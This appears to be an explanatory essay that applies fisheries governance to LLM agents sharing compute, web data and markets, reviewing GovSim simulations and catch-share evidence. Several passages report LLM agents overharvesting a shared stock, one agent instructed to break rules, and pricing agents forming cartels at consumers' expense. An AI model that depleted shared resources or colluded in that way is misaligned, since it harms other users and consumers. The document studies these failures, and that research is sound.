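# What fisheries governance suggests for LLM agents that share resources

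## Why shared resources are overused, and what LLM agents share

Fisheries governance is the set of rules, rights and organisations that determine who may catch fish, where, and how much. Fish in open water are a standard example of a common-pool resource, which means that it is hard to exclude users, and whatever one user takes leaves less for the others. Pastures, groundwater basins and irrigation canals are also common-pool resources.

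An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions over many steps. Many such agents, run by different people and firms, now use the same computing capacity, read the same websites and trade in the same online markets. How far lessons from fisheries apply to these agents depends on why people overfish and on whether the resources the agents share behave like fish stocks.

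### The open-access problem

Under open access, anyone may take as much as they like. In 1954, the economist Scott Gordon worked out what this does to a fishery. His argument is usually presented as the Gordon–Schaefer model, which combines it with the biologist Milner Schaefer's description of a fish stock. The stock, S, is the amount of fish present at a given time. The model has three parts.

A fish stock of size S grows each year by rS(1 − S/K), where K is the largest stock the water can support and r is the rate at which the stock grows when fish are few. Growth is slow when there are few fish to breed or when the water is nearly full, and it peaks when the stock is half of K. The sustainable yield is the amount the stock adds in a year, which fishers can take without shrinking the stock.

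The catch is qES. E is fishing effort, which one can think of as the number of boats that fish for a season, and q is the fraction of the stock S that one boat takes. A boat therefore catches twice as much from a stock twice as large.

If each unit of fish sells at a price p and each boat has a cost c, a boat that catches qS makes a profit of pqS − c. More boats enter while this profit is above zero. As they do, the stock S falls and each boat catches less, until profit reaches zero and entry stops.

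In this example, K = 100, r = 1, q = 0.01, the price is 1 and each boat costs 0.2. In the long run, a fleet of E boats leaves a stock of 100 − E, the level at which growth equals catch.

| Boats | Stock | Yearly catch | Total cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (most profitable) | 60 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 50 (largest catch) | 50 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| 80 (open access) | 20 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Under open access, the fleet settles at 80 boats, each catching 0.2, which just covers its cost. Forty boats would catch 50% more fish in total and make a combined profit of 16.

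The fleet grows past 40 boats because the forty-first is still profitable for its owner. Once it joins, the stock settles at 59 and each boat's annual catch falls from 0.60 to 0.59. The new boat clears 0.39 after costs, while the other 40 lose 0.01 each, or 0.40 in total. The fleet as a whole is slightly worse off, even though adding the boat made sense for its owner. An owner considering a forty-second boat faces almost the same calculation.

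*Bioeconomic Models*, from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO), shows that under the model's assumptions, open-access fishing effort is always twice the most profitable effort. In its example, a fishery with room for 3.5 million tonnes of fish, 289 vessels would earn the most, but open access attracts 578. If vessels enter and leave gradually, in proportion to profit, the fleet grows past 630 and the fishery takes about 50 years to settle.

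Under open access, the stock settles at c/(pq), which does not depend on the growth rate r. Breeding fast does not protect a species, because it attracts more boats. The stock does depend on the cost of fishing. If the cost per boat in the example halves to 0.1, the fleet grows to 90, the stock falls to 10 and the total catch drops to 9, so each boat catches less.

In the model, fishing also becomes unprofitable before the last fish is gone, so the stock never dies out. FAO notes that this holds only if the remaining stock is large enough to sustain itself. Webster's *Beyond the Tragedy in Global Fisheries* gives more reasons to doubt that result. Some fish gather in schools that are easy to catch even when few schools are left, and better gear offsets the rising cost of finding them, so catches can look healthy while the stock is falling. The model also assumes fixed prices, fixed technology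 and a stock that responds at once to fishing, and real fisheries depart from all of these. It is useful for explaining the incentive to overfish but poor at forecasting when a particular fishery will fail.

### Hardin's argument and Ostrom's reply

The problem is best known by the name the biologist Garrett Hardin gave it in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which asks the reader to picture a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one more animal receives all the proceeds of its sale, a gain of nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the loss from overgrazing, so he bears only a fraction of −1. He adds the animal, and so does everyone else. The earlier example of the forty-first boat works the same way.

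Hardin thought appeals to responsibility were useless because voluntary restraint rewards those without a conscience. He looked instead to private property or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". In *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years*, Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019) reduce his remedies to government regulation and privatisation. They also point out that his real subject was human population growth, and that he overlooked Gordon's work on fisheries, published fourteen years earlier.

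Their main objection is that Hardin treated a commons and open access as the same thing. A village can own a pasture in common and still have strict rules about who grazes what. According to the historical research that Webster draws on, medieval English commons had such rules, and the overgrazing of the period came largely from powerful outsiders and economic change. Hardin eventually conceded part of this, and in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1998) he called omitting the word "unmanaged" his weightiest mistake. With that word added, his argument describes open access well, but it doesn't settle whether users can end open access by themselves.

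The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who received the Nobel Prize in economics in 2009, spent much of her career on that question and summarises her answer in a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009). In laboratory experiments, people overharvested, as the theory predicts, when they harvested anonymously and could not talk, but not when they could talk face to face. In the field, some but not all groups of users wrote their own rules, kept to them as long as they believed most others did, watched one another, and punished offenders even though this left them worse off.

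It is hard to explain why users of a shared resource make rules and police them. Good rules benefit every user, including those who did nothing to bring them about, so each user has a reason to leave the work to others. The same is true of policing. A theory in which people only maximise their short-term gain would not predict that users do either.

Ostrom first searched her cases for particular rules that the long-lived systems had in common, and found none. She then moved up a level of generality. Her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* proposed eight design principles that lasting institutions tended to share and failed ones tended to lack:

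1. Clear boundaries, both of the resource and of the group that may harvest it.
2. Rules that suit local conditions and keep each user's benefits in proportion to costs.
3. A say in changing the rules for most of the people who must follow them.
4. Monitors who check the resource and the users, and who answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Graduated sanctions, which depend on the seriousness and context of the offence.
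6. Quick and cheap local ways to settle disputes.
7. Freedom from government challenge to the users' right to organise.
8. For large resources, several layers of organisation, with local bodies nested inside wider ones.

The fifth principle puzzled Ostrom because the first penalty was often far too small to outweigh the gain from cheating. She argued that a small fine works mainly as information. The offender learns that others have noticed, and everyone else is reassured that somebody is checking. This argument assumes that people cooperate when they think others are cooperating.

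Ostrom reports that Michael Cox coded 33 studies that had assessed the principles. Twenty-four were moderately or highly supportive, and one was strongly negative. Only two of the 33 concerned inshore fisheries alone, so most of the support comes from forests, irrigation and other resources. Ostrom also warned against using the principles as blueprints. They describe institutions that lasted, and copying the outward form of those institutions may not reproduce what made them last.

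Edella Schlager compared documented inshore fisheries by the rights that fishers held. Fishers who could enter, harvest and manage the fishery were able to organise themselves, and the right to exclude outsiders helped them further. Being able to sell their rights mattered much less than economists had claimed.

### Four remedies

Governments and fishing communities have tried many ways out of open access. Four of them recur in the cases that follow, often in combination.

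A total catch limit, which fisheries managers call the total allowable catch (TAC), is the most that all users together may take in a season. In the worked example, a limit of 24 would hold the stock at 60 but would not protect the profit. The profit of 16 that forty boats earn together would attract more boats, and a new boat could get part of the 24 only by catching it before the season closes. The US fisheries agency's *Catch Shares Factsheet* describes the result as a race to fish, with too much equipment and unsafe practices. Suppose each boat costs 0.2 however few days it fishes. Boats would then keep joining until 120 of them shared a catch worth 24, and the season would shrink to a third of its former length. The stock would stay at 60, but the cost of the boats would equal the value of the catch, leaving no profit.

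A catch share is a secure right to a stated part of the total catch limit, held by a person, a firm or a group. In the United States it is usually a percentage of each year's limit, which is how the Center for Agriculture and Food Systems' *Fair Shares* (2026) defines quota share. A holder with 5 per cent may catch 1.2 units when the limit is 24, and 1.0 when managers cut it to 20. Holders gain nothing by racing, because their fish are reserved whatever the date, and a healthier stock makes their shares more valuable. Catch shares require somebody to count each holder's catch, whereas a limit on the whole fleet requires only a total.

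An individual transferable quota, or ITQ, is a catch share that its holder may sell or lease. Trade can move fishing to the boats that do it most cheaply, but it can also concentrate the rights in a few hands. Non-tradable shares avoid that concentration but give up the cost savings. NOAA Fisheries counts 17 catch share programmes in the United States (*Catch Shares*) and advises that such programmes do not suit every fishery.

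A territorial use right, or TURF, is a group's exclusive right to fish a stated area. Americans class it as a kind of catch share, but it works differently because the holder gets an area to fish instead of an amount to catch. A group that controls a bay benefits from leaving animals there if they stay, as shellfish on the sea floor mostly do, whereas tuna swim away and others catch them.

Under co-management, users and a government make and enforce rules together. According to the glossary of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American environmental group, each side has specific rights and responsibilities over information and decisions. A co-managed fishery still needs some limit on fishing, which may be any of the other three remedies. The hope is that fishers will supply better information and obey rules they helped write.

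### LLM agents and their operators

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an LLM agent as a language model inside a loop. The model produces a plan for the next step of a task. Surrounding software turns the plan into an action, such as a web request or a purchase, and feeds the outcome back to the model, which then produces the next plan. An operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for it.

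A fisher's role is therefore split between the operator and the agent. The operator gains from the harvest and is the one an authority can fine or exclude, while the agent does the harvesting. Reid and colleagues consider this separation a particular danger because an operator may assume that an agent will leave something for others, and an agent without that instruction may not consider it. The agent also faces no real consequences for breaking a rule. A penalty can affect its behaviour only if the operator changes its instructions or the penalty is included in the information the model acts on.

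Adding a fishing boat takes capital and months of work, whereas an operator can start another copy of an agent in moments and pay for it by use. In the fishery model, a lower cost of effort leads to a smaller stock. Fishers also follow one another to good grounds, but they judge for themselves. Many operators rely on the same few commercial LLMs, so their agents may respond to the same signal in the same way at the same time.

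Competition between operators looks much more familiar. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint fails here because an operator whose agents hold back soon loses out to operators whose agents do not. Hardin made the same argument about conscience, and Ostrom's reply applies wherever the operators can meet, make agreements and check on one another. The agents can also communicate. Researchers have begun to study them in the fishers' position, notably in GovSim, a simulation in which LLM agents repeatedly harvest one renewable resource and talk between harvests.

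### What gets used up

In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues call the codebases, databases and computing capacity that agents share "artificial commons", and expect the old failures of collective action to reappear in them. The label is useful, but it covers resources that run out in quite different ways.

Compute, meaning processor time and the allowances that ration it, becomes congested when too many requests arrive at once. Requests then queue or fail, but capacity returns when demand falls. Idle processor time can't be saved, so an agent that holds back today leaves nothing extra for tomorrow. Compute doesn't reproduce or die out as fish do, so the growth equation doesn't apply to it.

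The race to fish does have a counterpart among LLM agents. Reid and colleagues give the example of a team of agents that share a pool of credits for an online service, refilled every day. Each agent uses the service whenever doing so helps its own task. The pool runs out well before the refill, and every task stalls, including those of the agents that used little. In fisheries terms, this is a total catch limit without catch shares. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of LLM agents that share an electricity reserve, includes compute capacity among the resources whose use now changes how much is available later. This is true of a pool of credits until the next refill, but using a processor now doesn't change how much processing capacity is available later.

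Compute also fits only half of the definition of a common-pool resource, because its owner can usually shut a user out by closing an account. The commons problem arises mainly among users who already have access, when the agents of one firm or the members of one research cluster draw on a single allocation.

Reading a web page, by contrast, does not use it up. *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (Hess and Ostrom, 2003) considered how far research on common-pool resources could help in analysing scholarly information. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies that research tradition to AI. It argues that copying a dataset does not diminish it, and that the scarcity lies in the effort and money somebody must supply to host, document and maintain it.

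On the open web, crawlers, the programs that fetch pages in bulk, draw on two resources. One is the capacity of the host's servers, which behaves like compute and recovers when the traffic stops. The other is people's willingness to publish openly, which is the closest thing to a fish stock in any of the agents' settings. It builds up slowly, future supply depends on how much of it is left, and a site that has moved behind a login may never reopen. But it has no known growth rate, and nobody can survey it as biologists survey cod. Unlike fish, publishers can also respond to the harvest by restricting access.

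Online markets can lose competition, attention and trust. A message to a buyer costs an agent's operator almost nothing to send but takes the buyer time to read, so every operator has a reason to send more than buyers as a group would want. Trust declines in a similar way when false reviews or false claims lead buyers to doubt honest sellers too. These cases fit Hardin's description of pollution as the commons problem in reverse, in which people put something harmful in instead of taking something out. His examples ranged from sewage to advertising signs. He thought private property, his answer to overgrazing, did little against pollution, for which he proposed laws and taxes. If he was right about that, catch shares may be a poor guide to controlling spam.

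The fisheries analogy fails altogether for agents that compete in a market, because sellers who agree to hold back form a cartel at their customers' expense, whereas fishers who do so preserve the stock. Reid and colleagues note that when pricing agents reach such an arrangement, with or without instructions, their operators usually benefit while consumers and the integrity of the market suffer. Agents that have become good at mutual restraint would therefore be unwelcome in a market, and an institution that lets users talk and make their own rules could do harm there.

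### From fisheries to predictions

Interest in applying ideas from the study of institutions to LLM agents has grown faster than the evidence for doing so. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) derives seven principles for populations of agents from political economy and organisational theory, and calls for experiments that compare institutional arrangements. Fisheries can suggest which arrangements to compare, since governments have already tried competing ones on real fish stocks and experienced the results.

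A fishery result should apply to LLM agents only where its cause is also present. Results that depend on a breeding stock have little relevance to processors, but those based on a rush for a shared limit, or on users reporting their own catch, may be highly relevant to agents. Each fishery case below therefore ends with one prediction about LLM agents that is specific enough to be proved wrong. These predictions are then tested against simulations and the record of compute, web data and online markets. Support from working systems counts for more than support from simulations alone, and an untested prediction remains a conjecture, even if the fishery it comes from has done well.

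## LLM agents in a simulated fishery without binding rules

To judge whether catch shares or penalties would help LLM agents, we first need to know how the agents treat a shared stock without binding rules. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation built to test this.

### How GovSim works

Five agents, usually all running on the same model, play fishermen who share a lake. The lake starts full, with 100 tons of fish. Each month has the same steps:

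1. Every agent privately chooses how many tons to catch.
2. The program removes all the catches at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, it hands out the fish one ton at a time, at random, until none are left.
3. A scripted mayor announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it freely in a group chat.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, it has collapsed and nobody can catch anything more. A run counts as surviving if the stock stays at 5 tons or more for 12 months.

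The instructions include the doubling rule, the income of $1,000 per ton, and each fisherman's goal of maximising his income over many months. They contain no request for restraint and no end date. Any limit the agents agree on in the chat is not binding.

A full lake can yield 50 tons a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons left behind double to 100. Each of the five agents can therefore take 10 tons a month, or 120 over the year. If each takes 12 tons a month instead, the group catches 60 in the first month, and the remaining 40 double to 80. The second month's catch of 60 leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 again and empty the lake, which holds only 40. Each agent ends with 32 tons on average instead of 120.

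The incentive to overfish resembles that of the forty-first boat. Suppose one of five agents takes 11 tons while the others take 10 each. The lake refills only to 98 tons, so the group must cut its next catch to 48 to bring the lake back to 100. If they share the cut equally, each catches 9.6 tons. Over the two months, the agent that took more gains 0.6 tons and each of the others loses 0.4, so the group is one ton worse off.

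GovSim is easier than open access in some respects. No new boats can enter, and the agents see exact catch figures and meet regularly. These conditions resemble the clear boundaries, monitoring and face-to-face talk that helped Ostrom's groups. The agents also know how many fish there are and how fast they breed, which no fishery manager knows. But GovSim is harsher in another respect, because fishing costs nothing and so stays profitable down to the last ton. In the Gordon–Schaefer model, boats stop entering while some fish remain.

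### The 2024 results

Piatti and colleagues report testing fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. They also used the same mathematics in two other stories, one about shepherds sharing a pasture and one about factory owners polluting a river. Each model played each story five times. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource from collapsing in 53.3% of its runs, but this rate varied widely between the stories.

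| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| All other models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row includes GPT-3.5, the two smaller Claude 3 models and every version of Llama and Mistral. Agents running most of these models used up the resource in the first month or two. Agents running GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo never depleted the lake, but GPT-4o's fished so cautiously that they averaged 71 tons each out of a possible 120, compared with 109 for GPT-4-turbo's.

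With only five runs, a model with a true survival rate of 70% would still survive all five about one time in six. The results in the table therefore distinguish GPT-4o from GPT-3.5, but not from Claude 3 Opus. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and their scores are now a historical baseline.

Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery was easier than the pasture because it involves one quantity, fish, while the pasture involves two, sheep and grass. Another possibility is that the models had already learned the dangers of overfishing from their training texts.

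### Greed or poor arithmetic

An agent that catches too much may give little weight to the future, or it may have miscalculated. To investigate, Piatti and colleagues gave the models separate tests of 150 problems each. In one, the model had to work out the largest catch per fisherman that would keep the stock steady, assuming that everyone caught the same amount. In another, it had to say how much it would fish, without consulting anyone.

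Claude 3 Haiku found the sustainable limit in 9% of the fishing problems, so greed isn't needed to explain its early collapses. Llama-3-70B found the limit every time, but chose a sustainable catch in only 4% of cases when the question did not ask for the limit. Across the models, the share of sustainable choices each model made alone accounted for 92% of the variation in how long the resource lasted.

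Piatti and colleagues then tried a prompt based on the moral question "What if everyone did this?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that, if everyone took more than a given amount, the resource would shrink the next month. The resource lasted four months longer on average, and each agent's total catch rose by 29 units. In the fishery, the fish stock had collapsed in every run with Llama-3-70B, Mixtral-8x7B and Claude 3 Haiku, but it survived every run after the sentence was added.

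This result is weaker evidence for moral reasoning than it first appears, because the added sentence gives the correct limit for that month, which many of the models had failed to work out. A fairer test would test the question and the number separately.

Simple learning programs can also sustain the fish stock without any moral reasoning. *Kant-Q* (2026) trained agents without a language model on a copy of the fishery. One group sustained the stock for all 12 months and averaged 113 tons each, though the catches were unequal. Agents trained with the Kant-Q method, which learns a single action for everyone, caught 120 tons each. Unlike the LLM agents, these programs had practised the game before the test. Their success suggests that sustaining the stock is, by itself, weak evidence of whether agents are cooperative in any wider sense.

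### The effect of talking

To measure the group chat's effect, Piatti and colleagues removed it for four of the better models (GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Qwen-110B). Without the chat, 45% of harvests exceeded the sustainable level, compared with 24% with it, averaged over the models and the three stories. More than half the messages were negotiation, and the agents usually agreed on a common limit at or below the sustainable level. Only about 1% of messages excused or punished anyone's behaviour.

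The evidence that talking prevents collapse is much weaker than the evidence that it reduces overuse. In the fishery, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo lasted 12 months with or without the chat, and the other two models lasted longer without it (10.5 months instead of 9.6 for Claude 3 Opus, and 10.2 instead of 6.6 for Qwen-110B). GPT-4o did benefit from the chat in the other stories, lasting 9.2 months instead of 2.4 on the polluted river. Across all the models and stories, the gain was about one month, which could be due to chance.

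Agents can also coordinate without messages if each one reasons its way to the same division of the catch. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without chat and changed only the reasoning steps that the prompt required. In one version, each agent predicted what the others would do and responded to that. This works badly when the agents are copies of one model, because they all make the same prediction and react the same way. The group caught more when each agent first worked out from the scene that the fish had to be divided, then took the share that matched its assigned role.

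### A greedy newcomer

All the agents in the basic game have the same instructions, but Piatti and colleagues also tested a version in which one agent has a different aim. Four GPT-4o agents first had three months to settle into a sustainable pattern. A fifth then joined, with instructions to make money, break rules if necessary and not care whether any fish remained. The others could argue with it but could not fine or expel it.

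Across the three stories, the number of surviving runs fell from eight out of fifteen (53.3%) to five (33.3%), and the average survival time fell from 9.3 months to 6.6. All the lost runs came from the pasture and the river. In the fishery, the resource survived every time, although the agents shared the catch less equally.

In one run, the newcomer made a large harvest in its first month and then cut back after the others objected, so persuasion can evidently work on an agent instructed to be selfish. But unlike the agents in the basic game, the four original agents were also told to care about their village and its people. The comparison therefore changes two things at once, the newcomer's presence and this added instruction, and the newcomer might have done more damage in a group without that instruction.

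### Repeating the experiment

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery game with three runs for each set-up and found the same main results. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo again kept the fish stock from collapsing for the full year, as did DeepSeek-V3, a newer open-weight model. GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and the Llama models failed within two months, as before.

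GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, also failed. Every agent caught exactly 20 tons in the first month, an equal fifth of all the fish in the lake. This looks more like a mistake about which quantity to divide than like greed. With the "what if everyone did this?" sentence in its memory, the same model achieved the maximum of 120 tons per agent.

Curvo and colleagues also mixed models in one group. When one GPT-4o-mini agent fished with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished in the first month, then reduced its catch after the others proposed a limit, and the fish stock survived in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, the stock survived in one of three runs. In groups with a majority of GPT-4o-mini agents, it collapsed almost immediately.

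Four GPT-4-turbo agents could not prevent the lake's collapse when grouped with one GPT-4o-mini agent, and these groups lasted 3.7 months on average. One possible reason is that a limit that is sustainable for a full lake is too high for a depleted one. If one agent takes 20 tons in the first month and the other four take 10 each, the lake refills only to 80 tons. If all five then take the usual 10 tons each, the stock falls to 60, then to 20, and runs out in the fourth month. The group therefore has to lower the limit after a month of overfishing, not just return to it.

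Curvo and colleagues replaced the fish in GovSim with household rubbish, which the agents had to clear at some loss to themselves, and kept the underlying mathematics the same. Nearly every model now lasted the full 12 months, including GPT-4o-mini and several Llama models that had emptied the lake in one or two months. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did when fishing. This is the most awkward finding for GovSim, because if wording alone can turn failure into success, results from the fishing version may not apply to agents that share processors or web servers, even where the incentives match.

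### Assigned identities and relationships

The way an agent's identity is described also affects its choices. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) tested this in a different game, a one-round game between an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. The agents ran on Llama-8B, Mistral-7B and two Qwen models. In the scenarios where the payoffs favoured pollution, agents given descriptions of their roles and motives almost never settled on the polluting outcome, even when they could see the full payoff table.

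Without those character descriptions, but with the payoffs visible, the two Qwen models reached the polluting outcome in 65–90% of cases. Llama-8B and Mistral-7B did not reach it in any version. At least for the Qwen models, apparent goodwill depended on the character the prompt assigned. An operator who removes the character and supplies the profit figures may get an agent that behaves differently from the one researchers tested.

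*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studied relationships between agents in GovSim. The researchers told each agent how much it liked, trusted or deferred to the others, and left the rest of the game unchanged. The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. In groups of three, wholly friendly relations produced clearly better results than wholly hostile ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. Both exceptions involved Qwen-3-32B.

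Agents told they had friendly relations did not reliably do better than agents told nothing about their relationships. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 performed about as well either way, Llama-3.3-70B often did better with friendly relations, and the other two models did better in some set-ups and worse in others. Hostile instructions look like a real risk, but adding friendly instructions does not remove the need for a rule.

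GovSim also gives every agent the same role and the same right to fish, a limitation that *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out. Many real fisheries have both large fleets and small boats, and the operators of LLM agents likewise differ in how much they can take. An equal split is an obvious choice for five identical fishermen, but users with unequal needs or power would find it harder to agree on a division.

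### Larger groups

Five agents can all talk to one another and see what each of the others caught. The incentive to hold back also weakens as a group grows. In the earlier example, the agent that took one extra ton bore 0.4 tons of the later cut. If 64 agents shared the same lake, it would bear about 0.03 tons.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested groups of up to 256 agents in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. To make this practical, they asked each model to write a strategy once, as a short computer program, and then let the programs play. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. The prompts asked for either a selfish strategy or one that favoured the group. In each round, a program could harvest with restraint or take twice as much. It could base that choice on the remaining stock and on how many players had harvested with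 restraint in earlier rounds, but not on which players had done so. The programs could not communicate.

When every program was instructed to favour the group, those written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini managed the resource well in groups of all sizes. But those written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached only about half the best possible result in groups of 64.

Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of others who earned more. The population ended at 91% of the best possible result in groups of four, but at 15% in groups of 64, where about four-fifths of the users had chosen selfish agents. Small groups sometimes consist entirely of restrained agents, which then do so well that other users copy them. Large groups nearly always include some selfish agents that profit from everyone else's restraint.

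This simulation of how operators might choose agents depends on the assumption that operators copy whoever earns most. It also leaves out the communication that GovSim allows, so it can't show what large groups would do if they could negotiate. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that GovSim's successes with five agents would carry over to the hundreds or thousands that may use one online service.

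### Newer models and a shrinking lake

Some newer models still fish the lake until the stock collapses. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, studied agents that write their own laws and compared them with a group that could talk but not make laws. The game adds one survival rule to GovSim. Each agent needs 7 tons a month, from its catch or savings, and leaves permanently if it falls short. Each model in the comparison group played five times with the ordinary 100-ton lake.

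| Model | Game lasted 12 months | Lasted, and no agent starved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 60% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 80% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5's groups lasted 2.6 months on average, about as long as the fishermen in the earlier example who took 12 tons each. Across all the models, hardly any single agent's catch exceeded what the whole group could safely take. The groups overfished because several agents each took somewhat too much.

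Mistral Large 3 had the opposite problem, with some agents catching too little to live on. Its groups never took more than the lake could replace, but on average fewer than two of the five members were left at the end. Every group would still count as a success if the only measure were whether the lake survived.

GPT-5.4 Mini's perfect score also needs careful interpretation, because the survival requirement may have given its agents a safe harvest target that the original game does not provide. They harvested exactly 70% of the sustainable amount and shared it equally, which is what happens if each takes only the 7 tons it needs.

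These eight models are smaller or older than the strongest ones available in late 2026, which may well do better. The models' success also depended heavily on the lake never changing. Rehm ran a second version in which the lake's capacity fell in steps from 100 tons to 65. The group could then sustainably catch only 32.5 tons a month, slightly less than the 35 that five agents need, so all five could survive the year only by saving fish in the early months. Without the power to make laws, 2 groups out of 40 kept all five alive, both running on Qwen 3.5 Flash.

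## Catch shares in fisheries worldwide

In GovSim, an agent that held back had no claim to the fish it left behind, and any of the others could take them the next month. A catch share gives a fisher such a claim by reserving part of the total catch limit for them. Supporters argue that catch shares end the race to fish and protect the stock. The evidence that they slow the race is much stronger than the evidence that they protect the stock.

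The fishery in the earlier worked example shows how one can occur without the other. Its stock of 60 grows by 24 units a year, and yearly growth cannot exceed 25 at any stock size. The table compares catch limits of 24 and 30, assuming the fleet catches the full amount.

| Yearly limit | One limit for the whole fleet | Tradable catch shares |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Stock stays at 60, but 120 boats race and make no profit | Stock stays at 60, and 40 boats make a profit of 16 |
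| 30 | Stock falls to 24 in six years, and boats race | Stock falls to 24 in six years, with no need to race |

With a limit of 30, the stock ends up near the 20 that open access would leave, whether or not anyone holds shares. Shares could still help indirectly, by giving holders a reason to ask managers for a lower limit.

### Alaska halibut before and after 1995

Pacific halibut are large flatfish that boats off Alaska catch on long lines of baited hooks. Managers had limited the total catch for decades, but boats still raced each other for it. By the early 1990s, the fleet was so large that managers opened the main fishing grounds for only a few days a year, usually 24 hours at a time. Fishers called these openings derbies. A crew that stayed in port because of a storm could lose much of its income for the year.

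In 1995, the US government divided the commercial halibut catch into individual quotas that holders could sell. The season grew from a few days to about eight months. A total limit applied both before and after the change, so the limit alone had not stopped crews from racing for fish. With its own quota, a crew could now wait for better weather or a better price without losing its fish to another boat.

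Birkenbach's *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"* calls the halibut derbies the most famous of their kind, but other fisheries had them too. EDF's *Sharing the catch means more for everyone*, which promotes catch shares, cites a study of several fisheries in which the average season grew from 63 to 245 days. Such figures can exaggerate the change in behaviour, because a fishery may be open for 245 days while its boats still land most of the catch in a few weeks. Comparing seasons before and after catch shares also can't show what would have happened without them.

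### Thirty-nine American fisheries

To deal with both problems, *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) looked at when boats landed their fish, and paired each of 39 American catch-share fisheries with a similar fishery that had not adopted catch shares at that time. The study covered every American catch-share fishery with monthly catch records.

The method subtracts the change in the comparison fishery from the change in the catch-share fishery. Suppose a fleet took three months to land 80% of its catch before receiving catch shares and five months afterward. If the comparison fleet went from three months to four over the same years, the estimated effect of catch shares is two months minus one, or one month.

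The researchers found that catch shares gave fleets, on average, about one extra month to land 80% of the year's catch. This is a much smaller change than in the halibut fishery, partly because some fisheries had little racing left to remove. Their older rules had already stretched the season or split it into several short derbies spread over the year. Monthly records also can't show whether a derby lasted one day or four weeks.

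The season became shorter in a few fisheries. After catch shares were introduced for New England groundfish, which live near the sea floor, the cod season lengthened but the haddock season shortened, both relative to a comparison fishery. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith report in *Slowing the race to fish* that the species whose seasons shortened tended to be cheaper ones that boats caught alongside more valuable species.

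*More Value From the Same Fish* (Birkenbach, 2018) suggests that a shorter season for one species may result from crews planning their year across several quotas rather than from boats racing. If a large landing lowers the price of a valuable species, a crew with a secure quota does better to spread that catch over the year. It may then catch its cheaper species early to free up the time. Records from Norwegian groundfish boats fit this explanation.

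Higher prices are a less certain benefit. Birkenbach, Kaczan and colleagues (2023) found mixed evidence for them, with gains mainly for species that have a good market for fresh fish. Birkenbach, Lee and Smith (2024), in *Counterfactual Modeling of Multispecies Fisheries Outcomes under Market-Based Regulation*, point out that comparisons like the one across 39 fisheries usually measure a policy's net effect without showing what caused it. They modelled the choices of individual vessels instead. There is good evidence, though, that catch shares slow the race to fish on average, which follows directly from removing the incentive to race.

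### Half the rate of collapse

The best-known evidence that catch shares protect fish comes from Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* They assembled catch records from 1950 to 2003 for 11,135 commercial fisheries, 121 of which had adopted ITQs or close variants by 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its largest recorded catch up to then.

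By 2003, about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed by this definition. The rate among ITQ fisheries was about half that of the others. Costello and colleagues then matched ITQ fisheries with others from the same ecosystem or with related species. Each year under an ITQ lowered the probability of collapse by about 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points, which roughly cancelled the average yearly increase elsewhere. They calculated that if every fishery had switched to ITQs in 1970, only 9% would have collapsed by 2003.

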